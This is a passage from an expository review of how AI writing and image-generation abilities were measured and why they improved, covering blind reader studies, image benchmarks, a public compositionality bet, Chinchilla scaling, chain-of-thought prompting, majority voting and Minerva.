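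The readers were right 46.6% of the time. If they had noticed no difference between the human and AI poems, they would have scored about 50%. With more than 16,000 judgments, the gap is too large to be luck, so they must have noticed something and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The five poems they considered least likely to be human were all by real poets, according to a summary on the science news site Scimex. Porter and Machery suggest that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. In their explanations, readers complained more often that the human poems made no sense than that the AI poems didn't.

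In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) objects to the word "indistinguishable". He found that almost all of ChatGPT's poems used the same few forms, so a simple rule could separate them from the poets' work. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. It was right about 88% of the time on both ChatGPT's poems and the poets'. Davis devised the rule after reading the poems, which inflates that figure, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse.

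Readers therefore missed a clear difference. Few knew much about poetry, and 90.4% read it a few times a year or less, although those who reported more experience did not do measurably better. Davis expects that readers would score very high if they first saw five labeled examples of each kind. The experiment did not test this, and practice had only a small effect in the GPT-3 study, which is a reason for doubt. But ChatGPT's rhyming stanzas are a much more obvious clue than anything in GPT-3's recipes.

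The poems were often weak. One imitation of Emily Dickinson describes watching a bird with the lines "I watched it with a gentle talk, And felt the world amass." Another poem counted as machine-written was the opening of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, so a reader who correctly attributed it to a person was marked wrong.

Porter and Machery also had 696 other people rate ten of the poems on 14 qualities. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) reanalyzed these ratings, focusing on the 230 readers who were not told who wrote the poems and had to guess after rating each one. On a seven-point scale of how good each poem was, these readers gave the machine's poems an average of 5.30 and the poets' 4.18. They guessed that a person had written 61% of the machine's poems but only 55% of the poets', so 47.3% of their guesses were right.

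The reanalysis found that, for the same reader and poem, each extra point of rating was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of a "human" verdict. The link was about equally strong for machine and human poems. Accuracy may have fallen below 50% because readers liked the machine's poems better and assumed that good poems come from people.

The influence could also run the other way, with readers giving higher ratings to poems they already suspected were human. They rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, but the consent form had told them that the study concerned authorship. Labels did affect ratings, since readers who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than readers who saw the words "an AI program". The gap was similar among readers given no label, who rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than those they attributed to a machine.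 These results come from only ten poems, so other poems might give a different result.

### Seven months of coaching

A one-line request does not show how well a model can write with more guidance. *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes how researchers gave GPT-4 seven months of lessons in Hebrew poetry without fine-tuning it. In each session, they introduced a principle, asked for poems that used it, criticized the drafts and requested revisions. GPT-4 then summarized the principle for use in later sessions.

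The researchers then asked for 30 new poems and used 18 in a test, chosen to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three of these and three poems by established poets, making 150 judgments of each kind. They attributed the poem to a person in 81 judgments of human poems (54%) and 78 judgments of machine poems (52%). In total, 153 of the 300 judgments were correct, and guessing would give about 150.

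These readers had more literary education than most of Porter and Machery's readers. Davis's rule would not have helped them, because GPT-4 wrote free verse. It never learned to keep to Hebrew rhyme and meter, despite the lessons. One of its poems opens, in translation, "The first time I said 'I', It sounded like someone else."

With only 300 judgments, the study could have missed a real but modest ability to tell the poems apart. The difference was two points, with an uncertainty range of about −14 to +18. The coaching also makes it hard to say whether the test measured GPT-4's skill or its coaches'. GPT-4 wrote its poems itself, but after months of criticism from people who knew what a good Hebrew poem looks like.

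### Trained writers against models

Readers who can't tell which of two texts a machine wrote may still think one is better. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked which text was better. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, and had them imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

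In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. They split each book into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to produce the original passage from the description. They left out the passage that the writers had to imitate.

Three of the trained writers and five general readers compared each pair of passages without knowing the sources. No writer judged their own work. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which most of the judges chose the model's passage.

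| Judges | Question | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, but preferred the model's passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning. As with Codex, the gain came from the training text. The two conditions are not perfectly matched, because only GPT-4o was fine-tuned and only on living authors, but the 45-point rise in preference for the model's passages is too large to dismiss for that reason.

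The 56% for general readers could be due to chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger version with 516 general readers, who clearly preferred the prompted models' writing but had no clear preference on style until after fine-tuning. For the quality of fine-tuned passages, the paper gives an odds ratio of 5.42, which corresponds to choosing the model's passage 70% of the time. The odds of choosing the model are then 70 to 30, which is about 5.4 times the 30 to 70 odds of choosing the person. The trained writers chose the model's passage less often, 58% of the time.

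Two passages in the style of the novelist Marilynne Robinson illustrate the difference. The human version begins, "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment." The fine-tuned model's begins, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." One trained writer praised the rhythm of the model's passage and thought the human one was unsteady.

General readers tended to prefer clear, easy-to-follow passages. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's point of view and to particular images. They also agreed with each other much more about quality, scoring 0.41 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. General readers scored 0.07 to 0.22, so a result for them is an average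 over people who want different things from a passage.

Fine-tuning also removed habits that marked the models' writing as machine-made. Pangram, a program that detects machine text, flagged 97% of passages from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between how detectable a passage was and how much trained writers disliked it.

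The experiment leaves some doubt about how much the model invented. GPT-4o may have seen the novels in its original training, although the researchers kept the target passages out of the fine-tuning and found little overlap in wording when they checked for copying. The task also suited the model, since the writers had to imitate another author's voice and work from a summary of an existing scene.

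### Using a model as the judge

Readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a language model to grade writing. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested this practice in August 2026. They collected 100 stories from Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, did the same without being told who had written each story.

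People rated the human and machine stories similarly. They gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, and the machine stories had a statistically significant lead on only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and richness of detail. Llama gave every machine story a perfect 5 for creativity and rated the machine stories higher on all eleven qualities. Its ratings of surprise in the human stories had almost no relation to people's ratings.

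Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it seems to favor a style that models share. A developer who trained a model to score well with such a judge could see scores rise while readers noticed no improvement, and a judge that gives everything full marks cannot show which of two models writes better. The researchers tested only one judge, and others may behave differently. The human ratings also have a weakness, because more than nine in ten raters were native Italian speakers and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, which may have made them sound more like a machine's.

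Simpler automatic measures did no better. One, the Creativity Index, measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web. Its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

### What "as good as human" can mean

Whether a model writes as well as a person depends on which person it is compared with and who is judging. GPT-3 matched unfiltered stories from Reddit when online workers were the judges. ChatGPT-3.5 beat lesser-known poems by Chaucer and T. S. Eliot among people who seldom read poetry, though Davis suspects that more accessible poets such as Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost would have done better against it. In the most demanding comparison, the fine-tuned GPT-4o beat talented young writers at imitation, with those same writers as judges. All the machine texts were about 500 words or less, so none of the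 studies tested whether a model could sustain a plot or a character through a novel.

Blind readers disagreed with literary reputation long before language models existed. Davis recalls an experiment in *Practical Criticism* (1929), in which the critic I. A. Richards had students comment on thirteen poems without knowing who wrote them. Some praised verse by Alfred Noyes that George Orwell later called "completely spurious bombast", while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received. A majority vote among general readers measures what they enjoy, which matters a great deal to a publisher, but it is weak evidence about whether a poem would reward a second reading.

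The need for readers and for human texts to compare against also helps explain why people noticed progress in writing through anecdotes before anyone measured it. A user can read a poem in half a minute and post it the same day, but a blind study needs hundreds of paid readers, and the model is often old by the time the study appears. Porter and Machery published their results on ChatGPT-3.5 two years after ChatGPT's release, and the models that Chakrabarty and Dhillon described in April 2026 dated from 2024. Each team also chose its own readers and human texts, so forecasters could not extrapolate from their percentages as they could from HumanEval scores. The anecdotes were timely but biased, because people mostly share outputs that impress them. A shared poem is therefore more like the poems that Köbis and Mossink's helpers picked by hand than those drawn at random.

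## Images from text: ratings, automatic scores and a public bet

People can judge a picture made from a caption by how good it looks and by whether it shows what the caption asked for. The first is a matter of taste, while the second can be checked more objectively, for example by counting the objects in the picture. Image generators improved in both respects during 2021 and 2022. Researchers already had a standard score for realism, but they had no reliable automatic way to check a picture against its caption, and people argued for three years about how well the models followed instructions.

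### From picture tokens to diffusion

DALL-E generated each picture as if it were text, as a sequence of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Ramesh and colleagues trained it on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet. For each caption, DALL-E made 512 pictures and a separate network picked the one that fitted best. Panels of five people compared these pictures with those from DF-GAN, an earlier system, using captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They found DALL-E's picture more realistic 90.0% of the time and closer to the caption 93.3% of the time, although DF-GAN had been trained on MS-COCO captions and DALL-E had not.

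DALL-E 2 and Imagen used diffusion instead. During training, a program blends a picture *x* with random noise *ε* and gives the network the blend together with the caption *c*. The network guesses the clean picture, and training reduces the squared error of the guess:

$$\lVert \hat{x}(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\ c) - x \rVert^2$$

The weights *α* and *σ* set how much picture and how much noise the blend contains. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise, estimates what picture might be under it, moves to a slightly less noisy version and repeats. Developers strengthen the caption's influence by having the network make each estimate with and without the caption, then exaggerating the difference. The result fits the caption better, but too much exaggeration produces unnaturally vivid colors.

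Imagen processed captions with the text encoder of T5-XXL, a Google language model trained only on text (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*). Imagen's developers kept the encoder's 4.6 billion parameters frozen, so training on images did not change them. A diffusion network with 2 billion parameters turned the encoder's output into an image 64 pixels wide, and two smaller networks enlarged it to 1,024 pixels.

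Enlarging the text encoder improved the images' realism and their match to the caption much more than enlarging the diffusion network did. A team could therefore improve its images by using a better language model that someone else had already trained. Anyone who followed only image research would have missed this source of progress.

Parti, which Google announced a month after Imagen, returned to DALL-E's method of predicting picture tokens. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, trained it at four sizes on the same data. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of realism for which lower is better, fell from 14.10 at 350 million parameters to 10.71 at 750 million, 8.10 at 3 billion and 7.23 at 20 billion.

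The last increase in size, nearly sevenfold, lowered FID by less than a point but changed some abilities a great deal. Asked for a blue Porsche 356, the 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean picture of a car that never existed, with features of several 1960s sports cars. The 20-billion model drew the right car. It was also better at spelling phrases such as "Very Deep Learning" on a sign. Across more than 1,600 prompts, raters thought the larger model's picture matched the prompt better in 62.7% of cases and looked more realistic in 56.8%. For fruit, vegetables and plants, they judged the two models about equal at matching the prompt. A forecaster who had seen the first three FID scores could have guessed that the fourth would be a little lower, but not that the model would spell better.

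Yu and colleagues found that training Parti's text reader on ordinary text beforehand helped only marginally. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that image models need a sophisticated reader. A text reader normally represents each word in light of the whole caption. The researchers replaced each word's representation with its average over unrelated sentences that had the word in the same position, which kept the word's meaning and place but removed all information about its neighbors. Three recent image models still produced pictures about as good as before, and still distinguished a white box on a black box from a black box on a white box. In these models, the image network itself seems to work out how the words fit together. However, the pictures were judged by a language model, and Imagen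 was not tested, so Imagen's finding may still hold for its own design.

### What the scores measured and missed

To compute FID, a program runs 30,000 generated pictures and a set of real photographs through Inception, a network that recognizes objects, and records a list of numbers for each picture. It then compares the averages (*μ*) and the patterns of variation (*Σ*) of the real and generated sets:

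$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The result is zero if the two sets match in both respects. A random sample of other COCO photographs scores 2.47. Saharia and colleagues reported scores of 17.89 for DALL-E, 10.39 for DALL-E 2 and 7.27 for Imagen. Yu and colleagues list DALL-E at about 28, so published scores for the same model differed even though the formula was fixed.

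FID ignores the caption, so a model that drew perfect dogs when asked for cats and perfect cats when asked for dogs could keep its score. FID also measures a whole collection and can misjudge the individual pictures in it. Yu and colleagues built a system that finds the picture in Parti's training data that best fits the caption. Its FID was 17.97, far worse than Parti's 7.23, yet raters who saw the two systems' pictures side by side found the retrieved one more realistic 54.8% of the time. Systems with similar FIDs can also differ greatly in realism. XMC-GAN, an older system trained on COCO, had an FID of 9.33, only about two points worse than Parti's, but raters found Parti's pictures more realistic in 91.7% of comparisons.

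Human ratings avoid these faults, but they depend on the prompts. Saharia and colleagues asked people whether COCO captions accurately described Imagen's pictures and the original photographs. The pictures scored 91.4 out of 100 and the photographs 91.9, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher. The researchers therefore wrote DrawBench, 200 harder prompts in 11 categories, including colors, counting, positions, misspelled words and text within the picture. Some of the prompts came from critics of DALL-E 2. Raters saw eight pictures from each of two models and chose the better set, or neither. They clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 and three other systems, both for quality and for how well the pictures matched the prompt.

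DrawBench also revealed a difference between text encoders, the networks that read the prompt, that COCO did not. On COCO, Imagen did about as well with T5-XXL as with CLIP's text encoder, a smaller network trained on captioned pictures. On DrawBench, raters preferred the T5-XXL version in every category. But the preferred images may still be wrong, only less so than the others. Each new comparison also needs new raters.

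*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaced the raters with software. The benchmark has 553 short prompts, such as a request for three apples or for a toothbrush below a pizza. An object detector draws a box around each object it recognizes. The software then counts the boxes, compares the positions of their centers and uses CLIP to identify the color of each box's contents. A picture passes only if it matches every detail tested by the prompt.

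On 1,200 pictures, GenEval agreed with human judges 83% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 88% of the time. The best model in 2023 passed 61% of the tests overall. No model exceeded 15% on relative position, or 35% when the prompt gave two objects different colors. GenEval covers only 80 kinds of object, 11 colors and numbers up to four, and it does not measure beauty, actions or expressions. Its detector was also less reliable on overlapping objects and clip art.

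### Five prompts and a hundred dollars

In June 2022, before the GenEval benchmark existed, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that DALL-E 2 could not follow complicated instructions. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube beside a yellow pyramid, it drew the right shapes and colors in the wrong arrangement. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to fix the problem. A reader named Vitor replied that the task required a real model of the world and was as hard as building general intelligence.

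They bet $100 on five prompts, as Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each had a picture that was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. The table lists the verdicts over the three years.

| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
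|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
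| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **0/5** | **1/5** | **2/5** | **5/5** |

DALL-E 2 usually included the right things but combined them in a more familiar way, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. Three months later, Alexander claimed to have won the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had run the prompts through Imagen, with robots in place of the people because Imagen would not draw human figures. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. By his count, Parti got two prompts right and succeeded on a third only in the eleventh picture, one past the limit of ten.

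Alexander's readers objected, and the data-labeling company Surge AI had ten people judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because the supposed bell looked like a globe and may not have been attached to the tail. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs seemed orange. Surge AI also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, and nobody who saw the fox mentioned lipstick. Alexander withdrew his claim.

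Five prompts are a small sample. Imagen had a clear lead over DALL-E 2 on DrawBench, but when 20 raters compared the two models' pictures for the same five prompts, they preferred DALL-E 2's on two of them.

Forecasters then repeated Alexander's mistake. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had 85 forecasters predict whether Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, would declare the bet won that year. The page shows a community prediction of 90%. The probability was 62% on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome. In January 2024 Chen accepted only the cat and the farmer, so he did not declare the bet won. Some traders were furious because the verdict depended on one strict judge. A single miss does not prove that a 62% forecast was unreasonable, but after the surprising progress of image generators in 2022, forecasters expected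 the next step too soon.

In December 2024 Alexander gave Imagen 3, a later Google model, three out of five, but no independent judge confirmed the score. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The bet allowed three years, although Alexander had originally guessed a few months.

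### What the win proved

The day after Alexander announced his victory, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that a company can create extra examples to fix any known failure. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. The model failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

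Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. GPT-4o also handled another prompt that Marcus tried, for a scientist at a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, and he judged the model markedly better than DALL-E 2. But his new scene shows that GPT-4o could not handle every combination of a few objects.

Alexander had already answered the broader charge that the models only match patterns. He thought "real understanding" was matching deeper patterns, so people and models differed in degree. He also reported that a model had failed on one of his own prompts, which combined the fox, lipstick, basketball and raven with a newspaper headline. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and suggested that a model could succeed by drawing part of the picture, checking the prompt and continuing.

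*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) tested a system much like the one he imagined. A language model turns the prompt into a checklist, and other programs check each picture against it. If a detail such as a color is wrong, the system edits the picture, and if the layout is wrong, it starts again. The researchers used GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, with a score that falls close to zero if a picture clearly misses any one requirement. The open image model FLUX.2 Klein averaged 63% on prompts with three requirements and 17% on those with ten, for an overall score of 34%. Checking and correcting its pictures raised the overall score to 71% and took an average of 14 runs of the image model per prompt. Generating 32 pictures and picking the best reached only 42%, so the gain did not come simply from more tries.

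These results support Alexander's guess about the remedy, at least for prompts made of countable requirements. They do not show whether the model understands the scene, because other programs wrote the checklist and did the checking. In a blind comparison on DrawBench, people showed no clear preference between the corrected pictures and the model's first attempts, for either quality or match to the prompt.

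### Old tests and harder ones

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best GenEval scores had risen from 0.61 to about 0.90 by 2026. Grading errors may account for much of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 examine 227 of their system's pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and it rated 190 of them (84%) correct. For instance, GenEval had not detected the stop sign beside an orange donut or recognized a blue carrot as a carrot.

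Researchers call this evaluator drift. The detector stayed the same while the pictures changed, so although it had agreed well with people in 2023, it became less accurate on newer models. The system in the audit had scored 90% on GenEval. If GPT-5.5's judgments were right, the system's true success rate was about 98%, minus any wrong pictures that GenEval had passed, which the audit did not check. People might also have been stricter than GPT-5.5, which is itself a language model. Even so, a lead of a few points on GenEval no longer shows which of two strong models is better.

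Hu and colleagues built GenOlympiad from 801 prompts that are hard for current models. One prompt is for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. To check the dice, the grader draws a box around each one and verifies the boxes. An ordinary program then counts the dice and adds up their numbers. The grader's answers matched those of human judges on 95.3% of 365 questions. If the grader cannot locate the objects reliably, it leaves the task out of the score.

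Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest among the image models, with 23.9 points out of 100 when an image had to meet every requirement. GPT-Image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI offers to software developers, scored 5.2. The generator that had drawn all five of Alexander's scenes thus failed on about 95% of these prompts. The scores support Marcus's prediction that failures would remain easy to find, at least through 2026, but they don't show how often the models fail on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose the prompts to be difficult.

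GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew each picture by writing the code for a web page, scored 40.5. A program can repeat a shape exactly 23 times, while an image model has to get the number right as it forms the picture. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote its prompts. On tasks with a hidden calculation, such as the dice, its score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, probably because the language model had worked out the answer in advance. On spatial tasks, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

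The programmed pictures were less attractive. On an automatic ten-point scale of visual appeal, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.61, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

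## Experiments on what caused the gains

A new model was usually larger than the one before it, trained on different text, and used with better prompts, so a higher score did not show which change had helped. Codex was a partial exception, because a GPT model of the same size solved none of the HumanEval problems, which suggested that Codex's gains came from its training text. In 2022 researchers published several more comparisons that held some of these factors fixed, and they found large gains that did not come from a larger model.

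### The same compute, divided differently

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who were studying scaling laws with OpenAI, recommended that developers with ten times as much training compute make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many training tokens. The models of the next two years fit that advice. Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on slightly less text.

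Hoffmann and colleagues checked the advice by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they fixed the compute at nine different levels and trained models of many sizes at each level, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At every level the loss was high for the smallest models, fell to a minimum and rose again for the largest, which had seen too little text. The researchers also fitted a formula to the results:

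$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term shrinks as the number of parameters *N* grows, and the last shrinks as the number of tokens *D* grows. Compute is about 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed budget can raise one only by lowering the other. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either would help equally:

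$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If *α* and *β* are equal, this condition keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, so both should grow with the square root of compute. Three analyses of the experiments found that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, close to the square root. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 3.2 times larger and is trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

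*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter and GPT-3 on fewer than two. By this rule, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Chinchilla was the full-size test of the rule. It was trained with about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which was over seven times its size. Chinchilla's smaller size also made it cheaper to run than either model.

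The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how Kaplan's team measured loss. Developers make large adjustments to a network's parameters early in training and smaller ones toward the end, and the loss improves as the adjustments shrink. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models and recorded the loss partway through, when the adjustments were still large. Short training runs therefore looked worse than they would have if the schedule had ended there, which helped make size seem more valuable than data. Many of the models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this error as the one big exception to developers always choosing nearly the best settings. Forecasters in 2020 could not have known that the error existed or when someone would correct it.

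The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward. Many later developers trained small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because when millions of people use a model, the compute saved by running a smaller one outweighs the extra compute spent on training.

### Written-out steps and majority votes

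Chain-of-thought prompting does not change the model. In ordinary few-shot prompting, each solved example consists of a question and its answer, while a chain-of-thought example also includes the working. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Minerva, used an example about a man named Terrell, who usually lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times. The problem is to find how many times he must lift two 15-pound weights to lift the same total. The sample solution multiplies 2 by 12 by 20 to get 480 pounds, then divides by 30 to get 16. Given a few such examples, the model also writes out its working for a new problem.

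In one problem given to Minerva, a basketball player makes twice as many free throws at each practice as at the one before, and 48 at the fifth. Minerva had to find how many she made at the first. The 8-billion-parameter model halved 48 once and answered 24. The 62-billion-parameter model wrote that 48 was the first number doubled four times, then divided by 16 to get the correct answer, 3. To answer immediately, a network has to do the whole calculation in the computation for a single token. If it writes out the steps, it gets a new round of computation for every token and can use the earlier results, which are now part of its input.

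In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning steps before answering. They tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. It raised the score of the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, from about 18% to 57%, but lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter model from about 5% to 4%. A researcher who had tried the technique only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

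Majority voting uses the randomness in a model's choice of tokens. The model solves the same problem many times, and a program takes the most common final answer, ignoring the working. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that this works because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers and very few right ones. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of its tries and spreads the other 60% evenly over ten wrong answers, a single try will probably be wrong, but a vote over 64 tries will almost always be right. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

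On GSM8K, a vote over 40 solutions raised the score of the largest PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting also raised the GSM8K scores of all three Minerva models, by 12 points at 8 billion parameters, 16 at 62 billion and 20 at 540 billion.

Picking out Codex's working programs required tests, but voting requires only the model's answers. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for either. On MATH, the Minerva model with 62 billion parameters scored 21.8% with one random try, 23.8% with the sampled solution to which it gave the highest probability, and 42.0% with voting. Voting on 64 solutions to each MATH problem gave 97% of the accuracy of voting on a much larger number, and on GSM8K 16 solutions were enough.

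### Training on preferences

InstructGPT's developers changed the model's parameters but not its size. The network that learned to predict the contractors' rankings gave each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). For each pair of answers, training reduced

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{better}}) - r(y_{\text{worse}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This quantity is 0.69 when the two answers have the same score and 0.05 when the contractors' preferred answer is ahead by 3, so reducing it in training raises that answer's score relative to the other's. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Without the penalty, the model could have learned to produce strange text that happened to score well.

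The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, so this training outweighed a 135-fold difference in size. However, they judged how well an answer served the person asking, and a small model trained to answer will look better than a large one that merely continues the text. Their preference does not show that the small model had as much knowledge. Even the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had scored near chance on MMLU, and training on rankings of everyday answers is unlikely to add knowledge of law or medicine. The experiment is strong evidence that GPT-3 had been much less useful than it could have been, and anyone who judged its abilities from its raw output in 2020 would have underestimated them.

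### Minerva, stage by stage

In June 2022 Google combined several of these improvements in Minerva. Lewkowycz and colleagues took PaLM models of three sizes and trained them further on mathematical text. They collected 21 billion tokens from research papers and 17.5 billion from web pages with formulas, keeping the formulas intact when they cleaned the pages. The largest model's further training covered 26 billion tokens and took about 8 × 10²² operations by the 6*ND* rule, or roughly 3% of the computation originally used to train PaLM.

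The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved at each stage. The prompt always contained the same four problems with worked solutions.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, with written-out steps | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| After training on mathematical text (Minerva) | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva with majority voting | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

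Training the largest model on mathematical text added 24.8 points, and voting added another 16.7. The model wrote out its steps at every stage, so the scores do not separate the effect of the steps from that of PaLM itself. The GSM8K results suggest that the steps mattered a great deal at this size, but MATH problems are harder, so the effect may have been different.

Training on a broad range of mathematical text improved MATH scores much more than fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training problems. That fine-tuning raised the smallest PaLM model's score from 1.5% to 5.6% at best, and it did not improve the smallest Minerva model's score at all.

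Lewkowycz and colleagues also looked for signs that Minerva had memorized the answers. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the most consistent votes and searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for them. None of the 250 closest passages contained any of the problems. When they reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers, the model did about as well as before. It scored 57% on Poland's national mathematics exam, equal to the national average for 2021. They also checked the model's working, which the scoring program ignored. About 8% of its correct answers on MATH rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, and 30% did at the hardest level.

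Google reached a score of 50% using the same network as PaLM, a small amount of extra training and 64 tries per problem. Extrapolating from the three PaLM scores alone would have suggested that this required a far larger model. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled between the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter models. If they kept doubling each time the model grew by the same factor, a score of 50% would require a model about a thousand times larger than PaLM. If the score instead rose by 4.4 points each time, the model would have to be hundreds of millions of times larger.

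Hendrycks and colleagues doubted in 2021 that larger models alone would do much better on MATH, and PaLM's 8.8% supports that judgment. Their mistake was to infer that scores would stay low. Minerva's score exceeded both their expectation and professional forecasters' predictions. Chain-of-thought prompting and voting also raised the scores of existing models, so the release date of the next large model did not predict when scores would next jump. A careful forecast would have had to allow for improvements that nobody had yet found, by estimating how often researchers find them and how well they combine.

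### Did scale do most of the work?

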